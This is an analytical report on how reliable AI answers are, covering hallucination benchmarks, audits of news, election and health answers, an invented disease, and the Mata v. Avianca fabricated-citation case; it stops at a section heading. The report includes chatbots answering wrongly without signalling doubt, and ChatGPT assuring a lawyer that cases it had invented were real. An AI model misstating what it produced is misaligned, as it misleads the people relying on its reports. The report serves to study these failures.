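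The 59% rate covers only the questions GPT-6.2 Astra missed, so it does not mean that 59% of the model's answers were wrong. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks the model second in accuracy on this test, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, but it gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it missed. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrong. It missed 21% in total, which gives a hallucination rate of about 12/21, or 57%, though rounding could move this by several points.

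A hypothetical model that got 40% of the questions right and answered a fifth of the remaining 60% wrongly would have a hallucination rate of 20%. It would be wrong on 12% of all questions, the same share as Fable 5.2. But it would answer only 52 questions in 100, so 23% of its answers would be wrong. Fable answers about 91 in 100, and 13% of its answers are wrong. A person who receives an answer therefore has more reason to trust Fable's, even though Fable is much less likely to decline to answer the questions it can't get right.

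A model with little knowledge can also get a low rate by often declining to answer. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' ranking, at 8%.

A model may also answer wrongly without guessing in the ordinary sense, because it learned a false statement from its training text and has no internal sign of the error. The rate counts this as a failure to abstain, although no penalty would have prevented it. The rate also leaves out lucky guesses, because they count as correct answers.

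Readers will see very different numbers that are all called hallucination rates. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, first gave a rate of 4.2%. Within about three hours, OpenAI had changed this to 2% and lowered the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. It described the changes as fixes to give the best estimate of the performance available to users. A model family is unlikely to go from 2% to 59% in one update, so the two companies are almost certainly measuring different things.

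Net scores have risen quickly. When the test came out, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the leader scored 13. A year later, Fable 5.2 scored 67 on a harder set of questions. Models can improve this much by knowing more, without becoming more willing to abstain when they don't know the answer.

AA-Omniscience tests recall, so its rates do not apply directly to answers based on a web search, where the model can look up what it cannot recall. When the search finds nothing useful, however, the model must again either guess or decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that their analysis also covers models that search.

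Artificial Analysis does at least penalize bluffing in its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, as Kalai and colleagues wanted leaderboards to do. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. The cautious model from the earlier example would earn 11 of those 15 points (6 for accuracy and 5 for never answering wrongly), and the bluffing model would earn 6.8.

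## Audits of answers about news and elections

News questions often have no answer key, unlike the questions in a recall test such as AA-Omniscience. An answer can also get every fact right and still mislead by leaving out a qualification or presenting one side's opinion as fact. Several audits of news answers have therefore relied on people to read and judge them.

The most detailed audit is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages.

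### How the broadcasters ran the study

The project team chose 30 core questions that audiences had asked, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Broadcasters could add questions about news in their own countries. In late May and early June 2025, they put the questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and collected over 3,000 answers. The main results cover the 2,709 core-question answers that journalists evaluated.

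Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material, such as "Use DW sources where possible" for the German broadcaster DW. Journalists from the broadcasters then rated each answer on five criteria, choosing no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know" for each. The journalists had to judge whether an issue was significant, and an answer counted toward the headline figure if it had a significant issue on any criterion.

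| Criterion | What a good answer does | Answers with significant issues | Lowest and highest broadcaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Gives sources that support its claims | 31% | 14% and 51% |
| Accuracy | Gets facts and quotations right | 20% | 8% and 40% |
| Context | Gives a non-expert enough information and the relevant perspectives | 14% | 4% and 24% |
| Opinion and fact | Makes clear which is which | 6% | 1% and 17% |
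| Editorialization | Adds no opinions of its own to the broadcaster's reporting | 6% | 2% and 15% |
| Any of the five | | 45% | 26% and 67% |

Another 36% of answers had only lesser issues, which leaves 19% with none.

### Missing context and opinion given as fact

The Belgian broadcaster VRT asked ChatGPT whether climate change was getting better. ChatGPT answered that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analyzed in 2024. A reader would conclude that it played a part in about 11% of them (25/219). Both numbers appear in the answer's source, but ChatGPT left out that the researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219 events. They found that climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%.

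When the Czech broadcaster ČRo asked Copilot what China exports, Copilot cited an article about a radio debate between two people with opposing views but gave only one of the views. A wider search would not have helped, because the cited article contained both. The system must have omitted the other view when it selected passages or wrote the text.

Radio-Canada, the French-language public broadcaster, asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs. Copilot answered that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners. This was the White House's explanation, and several economists had refuted it. Adding "according to the White House" would have made the answer an accurate report of one side's position.

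The three errors fall under different criteria, and none of the criteria separately measures whether an answer omitted disagreement between sources. "Context" comes closest, but it covers both missing viewpoints and missing facts, so the 14% doesn't show how often answers left out one side of a dispute.

### What the 45% means

Only 20% of answers had significant issues with accuracy, so more than half of the answers in the 45% figure were counted for other reasons. The 20% includes some answers whose main point was right, because one altered quotation could count as a significant accuracy issue. Among the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant issues with them.

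Gemini also raises the average a great deal:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the overall rate would be about 34% and the sourcing rate about 18%. The rate of accuracy problems was between 18% and 22% for all four assistants. Gemini was therefore about as accurate as the others, and its problems were mainly with attribution. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it credited a source in a way that was wrong or impossible to check. For example, one answer named NPR, the US public radio network, as a source, but none of the 11 sources it listed were from NPR.

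That kind of error may come partly from the request at the start of each question. The BBC and EBU suggest that Gemini may have responded to "Use NPR sources" by mentioning NPR rather than linking to it. The request also led to a strange answer from Perplexity when the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about this on GPB's website and answered that, according to the website, he had not. Ordinary users rarely name a broadcaster when they ask about the news, so they would probably see fewer of these errors.

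The results also depend on the choice of questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. The rate was 40% for the question about Orbán and 47% for the question about the death toll in Myanmar, which kept rising as rescuers worked. The same four assistants would have scored far better if more of the questions had been like the one about the World Cup.

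### Journalists as judges

The judges worked for organizations that compete with these products for readers. In the same report, the BBC and EBU warn that AI answers may be diverting people from news sites, and they want publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their work. CBC/Radio-Canada, whose English and French services both took part, is one of several Canadian media organizations suing OpenAI.

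A journalist who resents chatbots might rate a borderline fault as significant. This could inflate the number of significant faults for all four assistants, but it poorly explains the gap between Gemini and the rest. Some faults also require little judgment, since anyone can confirm that an answer has no links. Journalists are also well placed to notice errors about their own reporting. An outsider might have missed that Gemini wrongly listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Orbán's critics, when SVT had only reported their views.

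After the BBC's first test, The Decoder suggested adding independent reviewers and measuring how often people make similar mistakes. The larger study still used the broadcasters' own journalists as reviewers and had no human baseline. Without one, its finding that 81% of answers had at least some issue is especially hard to interpret, because a strict editor might find some issue in most human-written articles too.

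The journalists may also have differed in strictness. Each broadcaster rated about 120 answers to the core questions. With samples of that size, chance alone would put most broadcasters within about 9 percentage points of the average, but the rates of significant issues ran from 26% to 67%. DW, for example, found significant issues in 53% of the answers it rated and accuracy problems in 29%. Some of the variation may reflect how well the assistants handle each language. The study's design can't separate that from differences in strictness, so the results don't reliably rank countries.

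### Whether the answers improved

The BBC had tested the same four assistants in December 2024, so it could compare its own results from the two rounds:

| BBC results, significant issues | December 2024 (362 answers) | May–June 2025 (237 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion and fact | 12% | 3% |

If each answer is independent, the 14-point overall fall has a margin of error of about 8 points, so chance alone probably does not explain it. The 6-point fall in accuracy issues has a margin of about 7 points, so that improvement is less certain.

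In the first round, the BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity. In the second, the broadcasters used free versions to reproduce what most users see. If paid versions are better, which isn't certain, the comparison understates the improvement. The free ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. The models have changed since then, so the percentages describe the products of spring 2025 rather than those of late 2026.

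### Finding an article from an excerpt

Paid versions of AI search tools did not clearly do better than free ones in a test published in March 2025 by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes how the researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools. They asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries.

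The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with a rate of 37% for Perplexity and 94% for Grok 3. The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, identified more articles correctly than the free versions from the same companies, but they also gave more wrong answers because they declined to answer less often.

The task explains much of the error rate. The researchers chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the top three results. A traditional search engine can match exact wording, but AI search tools usually rewrite the query and search by meaning, so they can easily miss the one page that contains a given sentence. Some of the publishers had also blocked the tools' crawlers. The 60% error rate is therefore weak evidence of how often the tools would have been wrong about the news itself. The researchers acknowledge that the task may not reflect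 how people normally use these products, and they ran each query only once.

The test is more informative about what the tools did when they failed. A tool that could not find the article should have said so. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 excerpts, never declined to answer, and signaled doubt in 15 responses, so at least 119 of its 134 wrong answers (89%) came without a warning. Copilot was the exception, declining more queries than it answered.

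A few months later, the BBC and EBU also found that assistants rarely declined to answer. The four assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), down from 3% in the BBC's first round. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini filled gaps with explanation when the accurate answer was "we don't know".

Tow Center researchers also found that the tools sometimes linked to a copy of an article on Yahoo News or AOL instead of the original. A copy may be good enough for a reader who only wants to confirm a quotation, but someone counting sources could easily mistake the copy and the original for two separate reports, as with the newspaper and the travel site in the festival example.

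The researchers asked all the companies for comment. Only OpenAI and Microsoft replied, and neither addressed the specific findings. OpenAI's statement mentioned its work with partners to improve citation accuracy, and Microsoft's was about respecting publishers' instructions to crawlers.

### Asking the same questions every day

Auditors who ask each question only once can miss errors that come and go. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one day in five, a single test has an 80% chance of missing the error. Asking daily for ten weeks would catch about 14 wrong answers.

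The UK fact-checking charity Full Fact designed its 2026 benchmark to catch such changes. According to *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Some were about simple facts and others about contested subjects, such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers assessed the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratically important questions.

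The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods that circulate about the more sensitive topics. But some answers presented old information as current, and in a handful of cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent, including one in which it abandoned a coherent answer.

Several chatbots also gave rules from one nation of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout the country. A question about prescription costs, for instance, needs more than one answer, because patients pay a charge in England but not in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. Under the CONFLICTS benchmark's categories, these rules are complementary information, so a good answer would combine them. An answer that gives only the English rule could cite an accurate government page and still be wrong for a reader in Wales.

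Asking the same 22 questions every day for 70 days produces 1,540 answers per chatbot but covers only 22 subjects. A benchmark like this can show that answers are unstable, but not how often people encounter this instability.

Answers may also depend on who asks. In an example about the trade war from the BBC and EBU, the answer for Radio-Canada named Canada and Mexico as the main targets, while the answer for VRT in Belgium named the European Union. The report presents these as different facts for different users, but the difference may lie in the products, since the first answer came from ChatGPT and the second from Perplexity. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are studying how the user affects answers about elections. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that they think it is too early to draw definitive conclusions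 about accuracy or bias.

### Questions about voting

Voting deadlines and ID rules have official answers, so errors about them are easier to establish than errors about Orbán. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the organization Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The firm Dewey Digital asked questions worded exactly as they appeared in Google's autocomplete suggestions, and had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races by late October.

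Gardner (2026), the organization's founder, announced the interim results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. In an October sample of answers about voting logistics, 13.9% were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. If the 5.9% are all among the 13.9%, more than half of the outdated or wrong answers were unlikely to keep anyone from voting.

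Error rates varied widely by product. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The overall rate was 14%, so if the sample had equal numbers of answers from each product, the other four averaged around 7%.

Gardner does not specify whether the answers came from the companies' consumer apps or from their interfaces for software developers. The same model can behave differently in the two, for example if the app adds its own instructions or search tools, so the rates may not match what voters saw.

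The timing of the October answers may also matter, because some may predate a change to Claude. In mid-October, Anthropic announced that Claude would direct people with voting questions to data from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit, as The News International reported in *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026).

A test by The Washington Post suggests that such partnerships are not a complete solution. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the newspaper had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. Although OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for trusted election data, ChatGPT's guide for a Missouri address included a Senate race that did not exist, and Claude's guide for a Wyoming address listed local politicians as candidates for federal office. In 48% of cases, the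 chatbots failed to give the address's congressional district. Many of the errors came from websites that appeared to be partly AI-generated.

Results also differed by language. Gardner reports that the same voting questions got a refusal, an error message or no answer 32% of the time in Spanish and 14% of the time in English. The BBC and EBU found that answers in English were more likely to include at least one link.

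Even a careful auditor can pass a false answer if its sources are false. On October 20, 2026, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted fabricating survey data. By then several major poll aggregators, including The New York Times, had picked up its numbers. According to Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026), the fake pollster had reached AI answers about 15 races. Anyone who checked one of those answers against the aggregators on October 19 would have found several reputable sources that seemed to support it but all relied on the same invented poll.

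The harm from errors like these depends on how many people ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 0.51% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app were about elections or voting in a one-week sample from before mid-October. Its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share was above 5% on Election Day. Voters are therefore most likely to get an out-of-date deadline when they have the least time to check it.

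### Why the rates do not form a ranking

Each failure rate depends on the task and on what the auditors counted as a failure, so these figures don't establish that AI answers about voting in 2026 were far better than answers about the news in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed when the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources.

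| Audit | Task | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia Journalism Review, early 2025 | Identify an article from an excerpt | Incorrect details of the article | Over 60% |
| BBC and EBU, May–June 2025 | Answer news questions | Any significant issue | 45% |
| The same answers | | Significant issue with accuracy | 20% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Answer election questions | Any factual error | 36% |
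| The same answers | | Failure on accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |
| Gardner, October 2026 | Answer voting questions | Wrong or outdated stated fact | 13.9% |
| The same answers | | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |

Other tests of voting answers measured different things. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, September 2026) reported that nearly a third of answers were incomplete or outdated. That share includes answers that left something out, whereas the 13.9% covers only what an answer stated. *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings*, from the States United Democracy Center, reported that ChatGPT and Google's AI sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. An answer without that link can still give the right deadline.

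The audits could reach different verdicts on the festival answer "40,000 people attended", which links to the newspaper. A journalist using the BBC and EBU criteria could mark it as having a significant issue with context because it leaves out the council's figure of 25,000. It would pass under the Tow Center's method because it identifies the right page. Under the voting test's standard, it would be an error only if 40,000 was wrong or out of date. Full Fact would also check whether the answer was still 40,000 the next day.

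Comparisons within one audit are safer because every product faced the same questions and standards, but the results don't transfer well to other tasks. In the BBC and EBU study, Copilot and Perplexity tied for the lowest rate of sourcing issues, but Copilot had the highest rate of missing context (23%), probably because its answers were the shortest. In the Tow Center's test, Copilot declined to answer most often. A year and a half later, it was one of the two least accurate products on voting questions.

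## Audits of answers about health

In searches that Aral and colleagues ran in 2024, Google returned an AI Overview for 51% of health queries in the seven countries that had the feature. A year later, the share in those countries had risen to about 72%. Worldwide, the share for Covid queries rose from 1% to 66%. Only half of the Covid answers showed citations, compared with 92% of answers on other subjects.

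### Matching medical statements to their sources

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, tested whether the sources that models gave for medical answers supported them. Their automated method, SourceCheckup, has four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a medical web page and writes a question based on it. The researchers used 400 pages each from Mayo Clinic, which writes for patients, UpToDate, which writes for doctors, and the Reddit forum r/AskDocs.
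2. The model under test gives a short answer and a list of sources.
3. GPT-4 splits the answer into statements. A sentence that gives the rate of an iron disorder for men and for women becomes two statements.
4. A program downloads the sources, and GPT-4 compares every statement with every source. Three statements and two sources make six comparisons. A statement passes if at least one source supports it.

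The team tested five models in January 2024, and only one of them could search the web:

| Model | Links that worked | Statements with support | Answers with full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

According to the paper's summary, about 50% to 90% of answers lacked full support; the exact range is 46% to 92%. Aral and colleagues mistakenly apply this range to individual statements and describe the models as having web access. Only one model searched the web, and 31% of its statements lacked support.

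The other four models had to produce web addresses from memory, and they made many of them up. An internet archive had copies of at most 6.5% of the dead links that the researchers looked up. These four models' scores are therefore a poor guide to products that search. GPT-4 with search gave no sources in over 20% of its answers. If the 54.3% figure counts all of those answers as unsupported, at least 68% of its answers with sources were fully supported (54.3 ÷ 0.8).

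GPT-4 with search fully supported close to 80% of its answers to the Mayo Clinic questions, but only around 30% of its answers to questions based on r/AskDocs, which are more open-ended and often have no clear answer.

Doctors checked each automated step. One doctor read 100 of the generated questions and found that all of them fitted their pages. A doctor also compared 330 statements with the original answers and found all 330 there, along with six others that GPT-4 had missed.

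For the most important step, three US-licensed doctors judged 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with individual doctors about 85% of the time, and the doctors agreed with one another 85% of the time on average, so GPT-4 was roughly as reliable as a fourth doctor. It agreed with the doctors' majority view 88% of the time, but a majority view is easier to match because it evens out individual mistakes. In a separate check of 110 statements that GPT-4 had marked as unsupported, the doctors agreed that 105 were unsupported.

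SourceCheckup pools its evidence, as FActScore does, so it cannot detect a conflict between an answer's sources.

### Questions designed to strain chatbots

In April 2026, the journal BMJ Open published an audit of chatbot answers about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each in February 2025. The researchers counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson who followed it without professional guidance to ineffective treatment or harm. Of the 250 answers, 30% were somewhat problematic and 20% were highly problematic.

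The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots toward misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a physician-led evaluation of real patient questions in which 5% to 13% of chatbot responses were unsafe. The two studies judged responses by different standards, but the lower rate is probably closer to the rate in ordinary use.

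Open-ended questions produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. These questions typically asked for a list, which may lead a chatbot to keep adding treatments after it has listed the good ones. Closed questions often had one correct answer.

BMJ Group also gives Grok's share of highly problematic answers as 58%, or 29 out of 50. That would leave about five such answers for each of the other four chatbots, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that quality did not differ significantly among the five chatbots. The 58% may be Grok's share of problematic answers of either degree.

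The chatbots answered confidently, with few caveats, and declined only two of the 250 questions. Yet eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* reports that many answers either departed from the scientific consensus or used hedging that created false balance. A chatbot that hedges about a proven vaccine but sounds sure about an unproven supplement may still use a normal number of hedging words overall.

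### The Guardian's investigation of AI Overviews

The Guardian looked at Google's health answers in January 2026 and found an AI Overview that advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) reports that specialists called this the opposite of standard advice and warned that it could increase patients' risk of dying. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reports that other Overviews gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for age, sex or ethnicity. A reader could therefore have mistaken an abnormal result for a normal one.

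Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) reports that Google then removed the Overviews for two questions about the normal range for "liver blood tests" and "liver function tests". Google's spokesperson would not discuss individual removals but said the company acts when summaries lack context or fall short of its policies, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*.

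The Guardian found that a search for "lft reference range" could still bring up an AI Overview. Storyboard18 reports that none of the variations brought up an Overview when checked several hours after the article appeared, though Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode.

Fixing answers one phrase at a time works only if somebody notices each bad answer. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that this is unlikely, because harm from an AI answer leaves no record outside the platform and users have no channel for reporting it. The Guardian's examples don't show how common such errors are, because journalists chose them for being wrong. Patient Information Forum's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information* reports that 115 health charities and organizations in the UK have signed an open letter about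 the risk of misinformation.

### What an answer about fasting should keep

Researchers quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) say that clinicians "preserve uncertainty" while they narrow down a diagnosis, whereas models "collapse prematurely into single answers". A single answer can leave out disagreement between sources, such as that found in the CONFLICTS question about fasting with diabetes, where small studies found benefits but another page advised against it.

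The answer should first make clear which patients the evidence covers. If the studies enrolled only people with type 2 diabetes, the claim "Fasting helps people with diabetes" would extend the result to people with type 1, whom the studies didn't include. Medication also matters, because fasting is especially risky for people who take insulin or sulfonylureas, pills that make the body release more insulin. These drugs can push blood sugar dangerously low when someone isn't eating.

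An answer can attribute a finding to the wrong group. Aral and colleagues describe an Overview that said women who had an abortion faced higher risks of infection and bleeding, when the study it referred to had found those risks in women who opted out of one.

Readers should also know what kind of evidence is behind each view. People who join a diet study may lose weight whatever they eat, so a trial that randomly assigns some of them to fast is better evidence than a report on volunteers who all fasted. A page that warns against fasting may rely on no trial, only on what doctors know about the drugs, but that knowledge can still be a good reason for caution.

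An answer about health should also convey how strong the evidence is. If 30 people fasted in a study and each had a 5% risk of a severe drop in blood sugar, there would be a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) that none of them had one. A small study can therefore detect a benefit that most participants share and miss a serious harm that affects one person in 20. This is one way an encouraging study and a cautious guideline can both be reasonable.

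An answer that keeps all of this might read: "Small studies of people with type 2 diabetes found that fasting reduced weight and the need for insulin. They were too small to show how often fasting causes serious harm, and some medical advice is that people with diabetes should not fast. The danger of low blood sugar is greatest for those who take insulin or sulfonylureas, who should ask their doctor first." At 63 words, it is slightly shorter than the median AI summary in Pew Research Center's data.

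*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates the questions of whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. SourceCheckup covers the first two. The liver-test ranges could have passed both checks and still been unsafe for a particular patient.

### The invented disease

In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. The team described it in two blog posts and two preprints (research papers that have not been peer reviewed), according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

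The team left many clues that the work was fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and at least one paper contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up". Osmanovic Thunström adds in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the acknowledgments thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their lab.

By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing the made-up disease bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to too much blue light. Some of these answers responded to questions that used the disease's name. When Osmanovic Thunström gave only the symptoms, chatbots brought up the disease after more likely explanations, such as allergies, had failed to fit.

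*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India then cited the preprints in a paper in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal that later retracted it. Osmanovic Thunström told SEE Check that the researchers had probably asked an AI system for rare conditions and checked that the reference looked legitimate without reading it.

Before the retraction, a careful reader could have found two blog posts, two preprints and a journal article, but all five went back to one team's invention. If they had been independent reports that each multiplied the odds that the disease existed by 4, as in the festival example, together they would have multiplied those odds by 4⁵, or 1,024. Because they shared one origin, a reader needed to count the groups of patients that somebody had examined, of which there were none, rather than the publications.

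Nobody knows how many people received a false diagnosis of bixonimania. A viral thread put the number at 40 million, but aicentral points out that this is OpenAI's estimate of daily health queries to ChatGPT and isn't specific to bixonimania.

The case also shows that answers can be inconsistent. In 2026, ChatGPT's answer to the journal Nature was that bixonimania "is probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". A few days later, according to Futurism, its answer was that the disease was real. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at providing safe and accurate medical information.

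### Whether newer models do better

Some results from 2026 are encouraging. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, four chatbots each answered 11 questions about a wrist injury. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made no inaccurate or misleading statements, while Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each made them in four answers. None of the 44 answers met the study's criterion for potentially harmful advice. But 11 questions on one injury are too few to rank the chatbots reliably, because a chatbot that got 20% of such questions wrong would still have about a 9% chance of a perfect score (0.8¹¹).

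The 2026 revision of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, covering 20 notable models and four retrieval tools made for clinicians. It uses 100 real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. The systems' advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

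The clinical retrieval tools had the lowest rates. In *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) report that among the general models, GPT 5.5 had the lowest rate (8.9%) and the older Llama 4 Maverick had the highest (24.5%). This is consistent with newer models being safer, but the two models also come from different companies.

Specialists' ratings are valuable because AI judges are unreliable at scoring answers on an absolute scale. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study in which agreement between different models' scores was only about 0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4 had a much narrower task in SourceCheckup, which was to decide whether a page supports a statement.

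*First, do NOHARM* found that more than 80% of the models' severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a treatment that the patient needed. A citation audit would miss these. In a randomized study of 101 generalist physicians, AI assistance improved the physicians' plans, but they did not fully make up for the model's faults and often left out its good recommendations.

These results are for doctors' questions, which usually include more medical detail than a patient would type into a search box. They also don't show whether medical citations have improved since SourceCheckup. Agnoli and colleagues found a lower rate of support for health Overviews in 2026, 56.7%, but with different questions, judges and products.

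## Court filings with citations that nobody checked

The researchers who cited the bixonimania preprints had apparently not read them. Lawyers in US federal courts have a stricter duty than authors or ordinary readers, because when they file a brief, they certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. Hundreds have still filed AI-generated citations without checking them.

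### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the suit because an international treaty, the Montreal Convention, gave him only two years to sue. His lawyers argued that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) established how the lawyers came to support this argument with invented cases. Steven Schwartz, who had about 30 years' experience but had practiced only in state courts, did the research. His firm's legal database gave him limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". He told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit. When he then asked for supporting cases, and later for more, ChatGPT made them up.

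- **March 1, 2023:** Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the document. He had checked its style but read none of the cases.
- **March 15:** Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases.
- **April 11 and 12:** Castel, who could not find several of them either, ordered LoDuca to file copies.
- **April 25:** LoDuca filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written.
- **May 4:** Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be punished.
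- **May 25:** Schwartz admitted that the cases came from ChatGPT.

The excerpts should have raised suspicion. One invented decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, begins as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese and then becomes a claim by Anish Varghese, who was denied boarding on an overbooked flight. Another invented decision cites itself as precedent.

Schwartz had looked for the full *Varghese* decision and could not find it, but he did not tell the court. He testified that he thought it might be unpublished or hard to access, and that he "just never thought it could be made up." He had found two of ChatGPT's other cases in the firm's database, which may have reassured him about the rest.

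On June 22, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of an opinion. Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and wrote that the record would "look quite different" if they had admitted the problem in March or April.

### Asking the same model again

Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the other cases it had given him were fake. ChatGPT answered that they were real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main US legal databases. In May, Schwartz implied that he had asked before filing and that ChatGPT had misled him. In June, he said he had asked after Castel's order of May 4, when he already suspected the cases were fake. Castel treated the conflicting accounts as evidence of bad faith.

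The model's answers gave Schwartz very little evidence that the cases were real. A check helps only if it tends to give different results for real and invented cases. If a model answers "yes, it's real" for 95% of real cases and 90% of those it has invented, a "yes" multiplies the odds that a case exists by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. In the festival example, an independent count multiplied the odds by 4 and a copied page by 1, so the model's confirmation is almost as useless as the copied page. Whatever led the model to generate *Varghese* as a plausible case is likely to lead it to confirm the case when asked.

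Looking up the citation would have shown that it was wrong. "925 F.3d 1339" refers to volume 925, page 1339 of the Federal Reporter, which publishes federal appeals court decisions, and that page belongs to a different case, *J.D. v. Azar*. A newer model with web search might look up the citation itself. Its evidence would then be a page that the lawyer could also open.

### How courts responded in 2026

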